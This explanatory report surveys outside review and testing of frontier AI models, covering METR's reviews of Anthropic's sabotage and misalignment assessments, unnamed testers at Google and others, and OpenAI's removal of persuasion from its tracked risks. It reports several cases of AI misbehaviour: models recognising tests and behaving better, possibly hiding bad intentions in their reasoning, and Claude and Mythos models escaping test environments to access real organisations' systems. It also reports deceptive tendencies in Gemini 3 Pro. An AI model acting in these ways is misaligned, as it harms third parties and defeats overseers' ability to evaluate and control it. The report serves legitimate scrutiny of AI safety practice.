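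The agreement for both evaluations was unpaid and covered only AI research and development. METR drafted the summaries, Anthropic could review and edit them, and METR approved the final text for the system cards. METR can therefore vouch for the wording, but readers cannot see what Anthropic changed. The agreement's narrow scope also limits what METR's involvement can show about the rest of a card. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the card that the two models share, covers METR's findings in one subsection, alongside others on biological threats, cyber, safeguards, influence campaigns and prompt injection.

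### The October 2025 review: sabotage by Opus 4

The second form of outside work began when Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its deployed models (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) to prepare for duties that might later apply under its framework. Sabotage here means harmful action that a model takes on its own initiative and that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the assessment with an internal review and a review by METR.

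METR had broad access to documents. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it received an unredacted draft of the risk report on 20 August, and then the draft internal review. It also saw sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests and the evidence behind the company's decision that Opus 4 had not reached a higher threshold for autonomy. Anthropic let METR talk to Apollo about Apollo's tests of an early version of the model.

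METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that no training had taught the model to conceal a relevant ability. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. It completed only one interview before publishing and noticed no substantial inconsistency. METR considered testing Anthropic's monitoring systems with its own data but decided, after consulting the company's researchers, that the results would probably not be useful, so its work was a methodology review.

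The assessment covered nine routes to catastrophe, including poisoned training data for future models, a model that copies itself out of the company, and interference with decisions in major governments. It left out political bias and help for novices who want to make biological weapons. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might pursue bad aims and recognise tests almost automatically, without showing either in its written reasoning. METR thought this unlikely to create significant risk because the model's abilities were limited.

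A review can correct the evidence itself, as an exchange between METR and Anthropic shows. If training penalises a model for showing bad intentions in its written reasoning, the model may learn to hide them. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the models. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its assessment. Tests of the finished model alone might never have revealed this, because the problem was in what Anthropic knew about its own training.

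The final review lists three significant and nine minor issues, compared with six and seventeen in an earlier version. Some of the final issues were new, but Anthropic had addressed many of the old ones. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor. Those estimates mattered to the claim that the new model was not dramatically more capable. METR's confidentiality agreement let Anthropic review the text before publication, and Anthropic made no changes.

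### The March 2026 review: sabotage by Opus 4.6

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote a new assessment on the same subject, the *Sabotage Risk Report*. It covered eight routes to catastrophe and again excluded other harms from frontier AI. METR read the full text, including five passages that the public version omits, and a draft of the internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026) also drew on METR's own measurements of the model's abilities and on preliminary results from tests METR had not yet released.

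METR agreed with the overall conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it had more doubts about the argument than it had in 2025. It marked its position as "uncertain" on Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's assessment. METR worried that the model recognised artificial tests and behaved better in them, and it cited examples of misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had not caught.

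METR's other main objection was to how Anthropic had estimated the upper limit of what the model could do unaided. Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of employees, which METR doubted would reliably detect a dangerous new ability. Anthropic disclosed some weaknesses in the evidence only in private. It told METR that an experiment on whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected mistakes.

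METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new abilities. A reviewer could reasonably use this evidence in March, but Anthropic did not have it when it decided to release the model in February. Agreement reached after a release therefore supports the release decision less strongly than the verdict alone would suggest.

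### The May 2026 review: automated research

Anthropic's Risk Reports cover several kinds of catastrophic risk. METR reviewed only one section of the February 2026 edition, "Risks from automated R&D". In that section, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR read the section along with additional non-public material, and also used some of what it had learned in the March review.

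This time METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. The employee survey was again a central problem. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which can matter in a survey this small.

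The broader fault was that Anthropic's argument concentrated on full automation and neglected the possibility that AI might greatly speed up AI research while people still did part of the work. This could also contribute to a catastrophe, because capabilities might advance faster than the company could test and control them.

METR nonetheless accepted that the risk was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but that its own evaluations, and the absence of public reports of the model automating a key field, had since made the conclusion more credible. In the updated version of its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate. A company could truthfully announce that an outside reviewer agreed with its conclusion without mentioning that the reviewer found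 its evidence inadequate.

### The October 2026 review: misalignment

METR next reviewed "Misalignment in high-stakes settings", a section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Anthropic made eight central claims in this section, including that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that widespread and severe misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its list of threats was sufficient. The section covered Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model, "Model 2", which Anthropic kept for internal use. Written assessments matter more for a model like this because there is no public launch to prompt outside tests.

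The reviewers had much narrower access than a year before. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report. The 2025 reviewers could ask for test data and question an employee. Reviewers who see only one document can find gaps and weak reasoning, but they have little means of discovering factual errors like the one METR found about the pressure on the models' reasoning.

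Anthropic also had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. They expected the terms to differ for later work, because Anthropic had since announced a new arrangement for independent evaluators. As with OpenAI's right of approval, there is no sign that Anthropic used these rights to suppress a finding.

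### Which parts of the August report had an outside reviewer

The August 2026 Risk Report is 186 pages long. After an introduction and summary, it has four parts. Three each assess one kind of catastrophic risk, and the fourth discusses other matters, including departures from good practice in training and monitoring. Outsiders have published reviews of two of the four parts.

| Part of the August 2026 Risk Report | Outside reviewer |
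|---|---|
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | METR, October 2026 |
| Risks from automated R&D | METR, November 2026 |
| Chemical and biological weapons production | None reported |
| Problems in training and monitoring, and the benefits of Anthropic's position as a frontier company | None reported |

The lack of a reported reviewer for the weapons section matters because Anthropic had just changed its threshold for novel weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic states that its models may give significant help to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. An obvious question for an outside biologist is whether the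 models would have met the old one.

The change may be justified, because a model that adds little to what a skilled team can already do could meet a threshold that counts any significant help. But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, worries that the new wording focuses on one way AI could contribute to a weapon and neglects others. An outside reviewer could test that objection against Anthropic's unredacted evidence, which a commentator cannot see. This review would be harder to arrange than one of an argument about misalignment, because the reviewer would need both biological expertise and permission to handle dangerous details.

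Anthropic had also rewritten its threshold for AI research automation, but in that case an outside group, METR, examined the result. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement makes the missing review of the weapons section harder to dismiss, because it shows that an informed outsider may disagree with Anthropic's judgement that a model remains below a threshold.

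The last part has no reported reviewer either, although it covers matters that affect the misalignment argument. Mowshowitz describes sections on grading that put pressure on models' written reasoning during training, direct training on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. The first is closely related to the problem that came to light through METR's questions in 2025. METR had the internal Risk Report when it reviewed the misalignment section, so it may have read this part too, but it has not published a separate assessment of it.

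Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request an external review of a Risk Report, so the decision to seek more outside review does not rest with Anthropic's managers alone. Both Mowshowitz and The Next Web noted that the Trust had not requested one for the August edition. The misalignment section contains a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Claude may find real errors, but it is not an external evaluator, and the section is partly about whether models like it can be trusted.

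The list omits cyber risk. Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own to belong among the core threats, but finds the omission odd. Because of it, outside reviews of single report sections cannot cover cyber risk, however many Anthropic commissions. Outside scrutiny of cyber risk has to come mostly from tests of the models, and in summer 2026 these tests themselves caused harm.

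### The pause in outside cyber tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment built by an outside firm and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

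Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Its first search, of roughly 141,000 test records, had missed a set of records from tests with internet access. The company noticed them while assembling material to share with METR for an outside review, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

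One partner had built all four tests. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The models were also running without their usual cyber safeguards, which is standard because it makes such tests more informative, but it also made the error dangerous.

UK AISI reported a separate incident on 4 August. It had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and had deliberately given the model internet access, as was then its normal practice. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. UK AISI no longer enables internet access by default. Better configuration would not have been enough to prevent the incident, because the access was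 intentional and the model misused it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's incidents both to poor operational security and to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

Anthropic says it paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models after these incidents. The pause removed a form of outside testing in a domain that Anthropic's framework tracks, and the reason was danger to third parties rather than the cost, secrecy or lack of interest that might explain other gaps. It also limits what outsiders can learn about unreleased models, the ones whose abilities they know least about. If no outside cyber test can be found for a Claude model from autumn 2026, the pause may be the reason, rather than a judgment by Anthropic that no test was needed.

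## Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others: unnamed testers and missing tests

OpenAI and Anthropic usually name the main outside testers of their models. In 2025, Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, generally listed the risk domains that outsiders had tested but did not name the testers. The names of three testers became public in 2026, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta went from no reported outside tests to naming eight organisations, while xAI, Mistral and the main Chinese developers have disclosed little or nothing.

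### Gemini 2.5 Pro: four domains, no names

Google released the first public version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. The year before, at a summit in Seoul, it had signed voluntary commitments that ask developers to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments help assess their models' risks. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had done "pre-release testing", including internal development evaluations and "assurance evaluations". The card Google published some weeks later did not mention outside testing. Google then amended it to mention testers without naming them, according to *Open Letter Background Information* by the campaign group PauseAI. Google has acknowledged that UK AISI received the model only after its release.

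Google gave more detail in its technical report and in answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute. Outsiders had tested the model for risks in autonomous systems, cybersecurity, CBRN weapons and societal risk. The testers included civil society groups and commercial firms, which Google had chosen for their expertise and paid for their time. They had black-box access with the safety filters off, and the longest continuous access was between three and five weeks, compared with two to three weeks for GPT-5. But they used the 6 May preview, which came out six weeks after the first public release in March, so tests of it cannot have informed the decision to make that first release.

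The testers chose their own methods, which ranged from open-ended probing to large automated tests. They gave Google their analyses, raw data and test materials, and Google's staff rated how severe the harms were and wrote the reports. For example, an outside tester could ask the model about a nerve agent, but Google decided how serious the answer was. The severity rating bears most directly on the decision to release a model, and outsiders had no public way to dispute it.

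The Future of Life Institute (2025) counted only half a page on external evaluations in the 17-page model card, compared with eight pages on Google's own tests for severe risks.

### Gemini 3 Pro: detailed results from unnamed testers

Google published much more about what outside testers found for Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives outside results for every domain in Google's framework.

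| Google's heading | What outsiders tested | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | Help with attack scenarios | Saved time for trained users; little or even negative value for less trained ones |
| Radiological and nuclear | Potential for misuse | "Moderate", the second of four levels |
| Cybersecurity | Realistic attack tasks | Faster than people at some well-defined tasks; weaker on hard ones |
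| Harmful manipulation | About 75,000 prompts on extremism and harms to democracy | Few overtly harmful answers |
| Machine learning research | Ability to sabotage AI research | Better than earlier Gemini models, but unreliable at complex sabotage |
| Misalignment | Deception, and sabotage when unmonitored | A substantial tendency to deceive in limited circumstances |

Some of these tests measured something other than what their headings suggest. Google's thresholds for machine learning research concern whether a model could automate AI research, either by replacing a team of researchers or by greatly speeding up progress. The outside testers instead examined whether the model could secretly damage research. Google tested automation internally, using five of the seven tasks in the RE-Bench benchmark, and reports no outside test of it. Google's threshold for manipulation concerns changing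 people's beliefs and behaviour, which it studied internally with 610 participants, but the outside testers measured how often the model produced harmful content.

The testers seem to have had more say in judging severity than they did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The manipulation testers used their own system to classify harmful answers, and the nuclear result includes a rating. Google still decided what the findings meant for its thresholds. It describes the outside results in most domains as consistent with its own and concludes that they confirmed its approach to assessing risk was effective.

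The finding on deception was more worrying. Google's experts accepted that deceptive behaviour might affect users in rare situations, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was poor at acting stealthily and at understanding its own situation. That argument is reasonable, and Google deserves credit for publishing the finding. But readers do not know whether the testers agreed with this interpretation, and cannot ask them because Google did not name them.

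Google refers throughout to "third party evaluator(s)", so the number of testers is unclear, and the same organisation might have covered several domains. Every evaluator tested an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, and Google concluded from its own capability tests that the final version was not materially different.

Google did name one outside body in biology, Panoplia Laboratories, which ran a randomised trial of whether AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped novices with physical laboratory work more than the internet alone. The Frontier Model Forum coordinated and partly funded the trial. Google used the preliminary results as evidence about Gemini 3 Pro, although the trial had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. So Google was willing to name an outside organisation working on a sensitive subject, at least when an industry body had arranged the work.

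### Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4

In its July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as the outside testers of Gemini 3.1 Pro. It listed their domains as CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber and harmful manipulation, but did not say which organisation tested which domain, so readers cannot tell who examined biological weapons. Apollo probably tested for loss of control, given its usual work. At least one organisation must have covered more than one domain, since there were three testers and four domains.

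Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for details of its evaluations, and the Institute drew on both documents. Some of the outside testing the Institute describes may therefore have been done on the older model, possibly by different organisations.

Google again disabled the safety filters for the testers, but the Institute does not mention them having a helpful-only version, so refusals may have hidden some of the model's abilities. The longest any tester had access was two to three weeks, shorter than for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google says it checks testers for governance and commercial ties, and that their pay does not depend on their conclusions. It publishes its own high-level summary of the findings and has the final say over the text.

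Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and at first withheld it from the general public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on independent external testing for CBRN weapons, cyber and harmful manipulation. It places the risks of machine learning research under loss of control. If Google grouped them the same way for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the outside work on loss of control may have included machine learning research, but the published list does not show whether it did.

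Gemini 4 Carbon came four weeks after Argon. In *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented it as Google's strongest model, with particular strengths in cybersecurity and long tasks. Because of those strengths, the outside cyber results for Argon are a poor substitute for tests of Carbon. Carbon's strengths also don't imply that outsiders tested it, because Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* leaves outside testing largely to the company's judgement.

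### What a reader can check with only half the information

If a developer names the domains that outsiders tested but not the testers, readers can compare those domains with the ones in the company's framework. If the description is detailed, they can check more closely and see, for example, that outsiders tested Gemini 3 Pro for research sabotage but not for research automation. But without the testers' names, readers can't judge the testers' competence, look for financial ties, find out whether one firm produced all the results, or compare the company's summary with the testers' own account.

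When a developer names an outside tester but not the domain tested, readers can look up the organisation's expertise and funding, search for its publications and ask it questions, but they cannot tell which risks it tested. A specialist's name may hint at the subject, but UK AISI's does not. In August 2026, for example, Google DeepMind (2026) named Singapore's AI Safety Institute, OpenMined, AVERI and MLCommons as partners for a test of a small Gemini model. The method keeps the questions inside an encrypted environment so that developers cannot later train models to do well on them. A reader could not tell from the partners' names alone whether the questions concerned nerve agents or ordinary reasoning.

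*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacks the ability to scheme. Seven named people criticize the argument, so readers can weigh their expertise and Google can answer them in public. But the paper is a methodology review and does not replace a test of a new model.

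Under the reading rule for public evidence, the Gemini 3 Pro results count as outside tests "mentioned without detail", because no evaluator is identifiable. This category is broad enough to include both Google's domain-by-domain results and a single sentence saying that some outsiders took part.

### Why a company might withhold names

Google introduces the testers in its Gemini 3 Pro report without naming them or explaining why. Several reasons are plausible. Publicly linking a small firm to nuclear or biological weapons tests could make it a target for spies or criminals. Fortune noted that the Seoul commitments let companies withhold information that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. A contract may also bind both sides to secrecy, especially if the tester works for a competitor or if its involvement would reveal an unannounced model.

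Testers themselves may want privacy. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some evaluators prefer not to make their full findings public, and gave certain work by CAISI and UK AISI as examples. UK AISI said in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had until then shared results mainly within government and with AI companies. A private tester might also fear that the company will use the tester's name to endorse a release after only a brief or limited test.

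A company could also have less respectable reasons for anonymity, such as avoiding questions about a weak or financially dependent tester, or making it harder for the tester to dispute the company's summary. There is no evidence that either was Google's motive. Security cannot justify anonymity in every case, because OpenAI and Meta name organisations that work on biological risk, and the names of Gemini 3.1 Pro's testers are public too. A company with a real security concern could withhold the name for one sensitive domain and publish the others, or at least describe the tester's qualifications and financial ties.

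### Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers

The record for other developers comes mostly from the Future of Life Institute's company sheets, supplemented by xAI's own model cards.

| Developer and model | Public record of outside testing |
|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 4 (2025) | None reported |
| Meta, Muse Spark (2026) | Eight named organisations, each with a subject |
| xAI, Grok 4 (2025) | Cyber; testers unnamed |
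| xAI, Grok 4.1 (2025) | None reported |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 (2026) | Refusals in "a variety of domains"; testers unnamed |
| DeepSeek, R1 and V4 | None reported |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.5 Max | None reported |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | None reported |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 (2025) | A Chinese state research body, on "general safety issues" |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 (2026) | Company states that it commissioned none |

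For Meta's Muse Spark, the Future of Life Institute lists Apollo for evaluation awareness, deceptive alignment and loss of control, and Irregular for cyber. Scale AI tested the model's resistance to harmful requests, and Handshake AI tested its resistance to jailbreaks. Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio and Frontier Design worked on biological risk, helping to model threats, design experiments, run tests and interpret results.

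There may have been less independent testing than the number of names suggests. At least some of the biology work supplied expertise for Meta's own assessment, and the public list does not show which of the four organisations ran tests. Scale AI's independence is also doubtful, because Meta bought a 49% stake in it in 2025. The Institute found no information from Meta about its testers' financial ties or freedom to publish.

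The biology work did address a serious risk, because Muse Spark without safeguards met Meta's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological harm. Meta relied on its safeguards to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. Meta also had the outside tests finished before the model went into broad internal use, whereas OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 finished afterwards.

xAI told the Future of Life Institute in a 2025 survey that it had commissioned outside tests of Grok 4, but did not name the testers. It said some of them had a helpful-only version and more than five weeks of access, the longest period any company in that comparison reported. These would be better terms than OpenAI's or Google's, but nobody outside xAI can confirm them.

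Besides mentioning this work in the survey, xAI cites third-party testing in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) as evidence that the model could not match a human professional at carrying out complete cyberattacks. This important safety claim therefore depends on a tester whose identity readers do not know. xAI also states in the card that it did not evaluate radiological or nuclear capabilities.

The Future of Life Institute found that the Grok 4.1 model card specified no outside testing, and xAI did not answer the institute's 2026 survey. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) mentions third-party evaluators again. They tested an early version of the model, including the boundary between requests it accepts and refuses, "with a focus on catastrophic risk". The card describes a safeguard test but does not specify which catastrophic risks the testers covered or whether they also measured dangerous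 capabilities.

**DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral** did not answer the 2026 survey, and the Institute found no public mention of outside tests before release, so their outside testing is best described as "none reported." Chinese rules already require some AI services to pass security assessments, and the Institute notes that differences in regulation may partly explain why Chinese companies make fewer voluntary safety statements. Those rules do not explain the lack of reports from Mistral, which is French. Chinese companies and the state may also do some work together that is not publicly documented. But according to the Institute, no binding national rule in China specifically covers frontier risks, so a regulatory assessment would not establish that anyone had tested a model for loss of control or help with bioweapons.

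**Z.ai.** In 2025 Z.ai reported working with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which belongs to China's industry ministry. The Future of Life Institute describes the subject as "general safety issues", but the same entry also mentions external evaluations of situational awareness, scheming and cyberattack ability. It is unclear whether CAICT tested these, or what it found. Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside testing of GLM-5 before release. This is the only case in the table where the company itself confirms that it commissioned none.

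### How far to trust the Safety Index

Much of this evidence comes from the AI Safety Index, a twice-yearly comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators. Staff collect public documents such as model cards, research papers and news reports, and send each company a survey. This edition's survey had 35 questions, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it. The Institute also began asking about financial and governance ties and commercial dependence between companies and their testers.

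A panel of seven experts then grades the companies in six areas, though not every expert grades every area. The indicators have no fixed weights, and the Institute averages the grades. Three of the six risk assessment indicators cover outside scrutiny: independent review of the company's own evaluations, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws. For risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta received a D+, xAI received a D-, and the other four companies failed.

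The Future of Life Institute reported that almost no company obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. It considered Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's testers less independent because the companies paid them, and found that other companies disclosed little about their testers' ties or right to publish. It also criticised the lack of outside testing before companies use models internally. One panel member objected that the companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly.

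These findings are useful, but the evidence has gaps. The Institute cannot verify what companies tell it and assumes their official reports are truthful. It assesses one main model per company, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. It chose Grok 4.1 for xAI, so the outside testing xAI had reported in April for Grok 4.20 did not count. It recorded no independent review for Claude Opus 4.7, although METR had already published reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments covering Opus 4.6. One reviewer's remark that Anthropic had a "minimal external footprint" therefore seems too harsh.

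Some of the Institute's entries conflict or are easy to misread. The Institute says in its findings that only OpenAI disclosed how its outside tests related to internal use, but its own sheet gives that information for Meta too. It lists METR among OpenAI's testers but notes that METR's work did not directly concern GPT-5.5. In its pages on dangerous capabilities, it mentions UK AISI's work on Opus 4.7 only under cyber, but its page on outside testing also lists an audit of the model's alignment.

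The sheets are better evidence about outside testing than the grades, which combine many practices. Z.ai disclosed that it had commissioned no tests and received an F for risk assessment. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, which had not answered the survey, also received an F. The Institute's separate grade for information sharing gives credit for answering, but Z.ai and Alibaba both got a D.

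## OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its tracked risks, and other changed lists

A company can change its list of tracked risks between models, which also changes the questions it might hire outsiders to answer. OpenAI treated persuasion as one of four potentially catastrophic risks from December 2023 until April 2025, when it removed persuasion from its framework. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a similar risk to its own framework.

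### Persuasion as a tracked risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. Persuasion meant convincing people to change their beliefs, or to act on them, through written material or conversation. OpenAI was concerned largely because highly persuasive material usually takes people a lot of work, while a model could produce anything within its ability almost for free.

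Each risk had four levels. For persuasion, OpenAI based most of them on comparisons with human efforts:

| Level | Persuasive effect of the model's content |
|---|---|
| Low | Similar to a low-quality article |
| Medium | Similar to typical human writing, such as an opinion piece from a reputable news source |
| High | Similar to "a country-wide change agent" |
| Critical | Strong enough to get almost anyone to act against their natural interest |

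OpenAI would not release a model that was still at "high" after safeguards, or make a model more capable if it was still at "critical".

Besides political propaganda, OpenAI's category covered deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access). The company's sample tests included checking whether a model could get its own employees to run code with a hidden backdoor, or to copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new location.

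The 2023 framework also promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit OpenAI's evaluations, either by reproducing the findings or by reviewing the methods, though OpenAI would decide how often. In one of its two worked examples, which was about persuasion, a new model reaches "high", OpenAI adds safeguards that lower it to "medium", and an outside audit confirms this before release, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found".

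These arrangements came closest to being tested in 2024, when OpenAI rated GPT-4o borderline "medium" for persuasion and "low" for everything else. Persuasion alone gave the model its overall rating of "medium". In the text study, OpenAI measured how much GPT-4o's articles and chatbots changed participants' opinions on selected political topics, and compared this with the effect of professionally written articles. GPT-4o was more persuasive than the human writing in 3 of 12 cases, but not overall.

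To test the voice version of GPT-4o, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states without a competitive Senate race. The model's audio clips shifted opinion 78% as much as clips made by people, and its conversations 65% as much as human conversations. A week later, the measured effects were close to zero. OpenAI rated the voice version's persuasion risk "low", using thresholds it had set in advance.

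OpenAI ran these substantial experiments itself and names no outside organisation that repeated or reviewed them. METR worked on autonomy and Apollo Research on scheming. Nobody outside the company is reported to have measured how far GPT-4o changed people's minds, though some outside work was related. A few of the more than 100 individual testers listed persuasion among their areas of expertise. Testers also got the model to repeat false information and produce conspiracy theories aloud, which some feared would be more convincing in an emotive voice. In four of Apollo's tasks, the model had to use or create false beliefs in others, and Apollo found it weak at this. OpenAI classified this kind of deception under persuasion.

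In early February 2025, in a progress report on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) still listed persuasion and announced that a revised framework would follow later in the year. Later that month came OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), on a ChatGPT feature that searches the web in many steps and writes a report. Persuasion again has a rating of "medium" in the card, based on three internal tests:

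- **ChangeMyView** uses posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their opinion. Human graders compared the model's arguments with successful human replies, and rated a given AI reply as more persuasive about 80–90% of the time.
- **MakeMePay** casts the model as a con artist who tries to get money from GPT-4o. It obtained a payment in 36% of conversations.
- **MakeMeSay** requires the model to trick GPT-4o into using a secret word. It succeeded 24% of the time, against 62% for the smaller o3-mini.

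Two of the three tests targeted another AI model, so they are weak evidence about persuading people. OpenAI wrote in the card that it was reconsidering its approach because real persuasion also depends on personalisation, distribution and repeated exposure. It also argued that deep research was too slow and expensive for a mass campaign. The outside testers of deep research worked on privacy, forbidden content and dangerous advice, and biosecurity experts from the firm Signature Science tested its ability to design new biological threats. OpenAI mentions no comparable outside testing of persuasion.

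### The April 2025 revision

Seven weeks later the category was gone. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a capability becomes a Tracked Category only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
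- **Net new:** the outcome was not achievable at that scale, at that cost or by that kind of actor with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to repair it.

OpenAI says it based these criteria partly on Meta's framework. Three capabilities met the criteria. Five more became Research Categories, for which OpenAI promised to develop threat models and better measurements, and to publish summaries where feasible. The table shows how the main risks were classified before and after the revision, and in a separate framework that OpenAI published in 2026 to meet legal requirements.

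| Risk | December 2023 | April 2025 | Legal framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Tracked | Tracked | Three tiers |
| Biological and chemical | Tracked | Tracked | Three tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological | Tracked | Research | Included in CBRN; threat models still in development |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked, under autonomy | Tracked | Part of loss of control |
| Autonomous replication | Tracked, under autonomy | Research | Part of loss of control |
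| Deception of overseers | Tracked, under persuasion | Research | Part of loss of control |
| Persuasion of the public | Tracked | Removed | Harmful manipulation; no tiers |

The revision therefore split the old persuasion category. It kept deception aimed at a model's overseers in a Research Category called Undermining Safeguards, and social engineering as one element of Long-range Autonomy. It dropped persuasion aimed at voters, consumers and the public.

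OpenAI gave several reasons for removing persuasion. It already prohibited the use of its products to manipulate political views and investigated influence operations on its platform. It believed that many of the problems needed solutions across society, such as technical standards and laws for labelling the origin of content. It also said that persuasion did not fit the criteria for tracked risks. OpenAI repeated in its announcement that it would handle the risk through the Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

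OpenAI did not specify which criterion persuasion failed. It did give reasons for its decisions on AI self-improvement, which it called plausible, net new and potentially irremediable, and on nuclear weapons, a risk it said nobody can fully study without classified information. Severity is an unlikely reason for removing persuasion, because in 2023 OpenAI had described "critical" persuasion as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states. Measurability is more plausible, given the doubts in the deep research card. But OpenAI had created the research tier partly for capabilities it could not yet measure rigorously, and it did not explain why persuasion did not belong there. The last criterion may best justify the removal, since propaganda tends to work slowly and societies can respond to it, although an election result is hard to reverse.

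### The critics' replies

Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions for Fortune in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several policy institutes, said the decision ignored context, because persuasion may be existentially dangerous for children and people who know little about AI, or in authoritarian states. This is partly an objection to OpenAI's measure of severity, which counts mass deaths and economic losses but does not obviously cover the loss of a free election. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called the downgrade a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive.

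Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, worried about a trend in which companies stop prioritising risks just as models approach them. The timing partly supports this worry, since persuasion was the first category to lift GPT-4o above "low". But a "medium" rating did not restrict release, and OpenAI's models had not reached "high", so the old rules had not yet blocked a launch over persuasion. OpenAI's documents contain no evidence that rising scores motivated the change.

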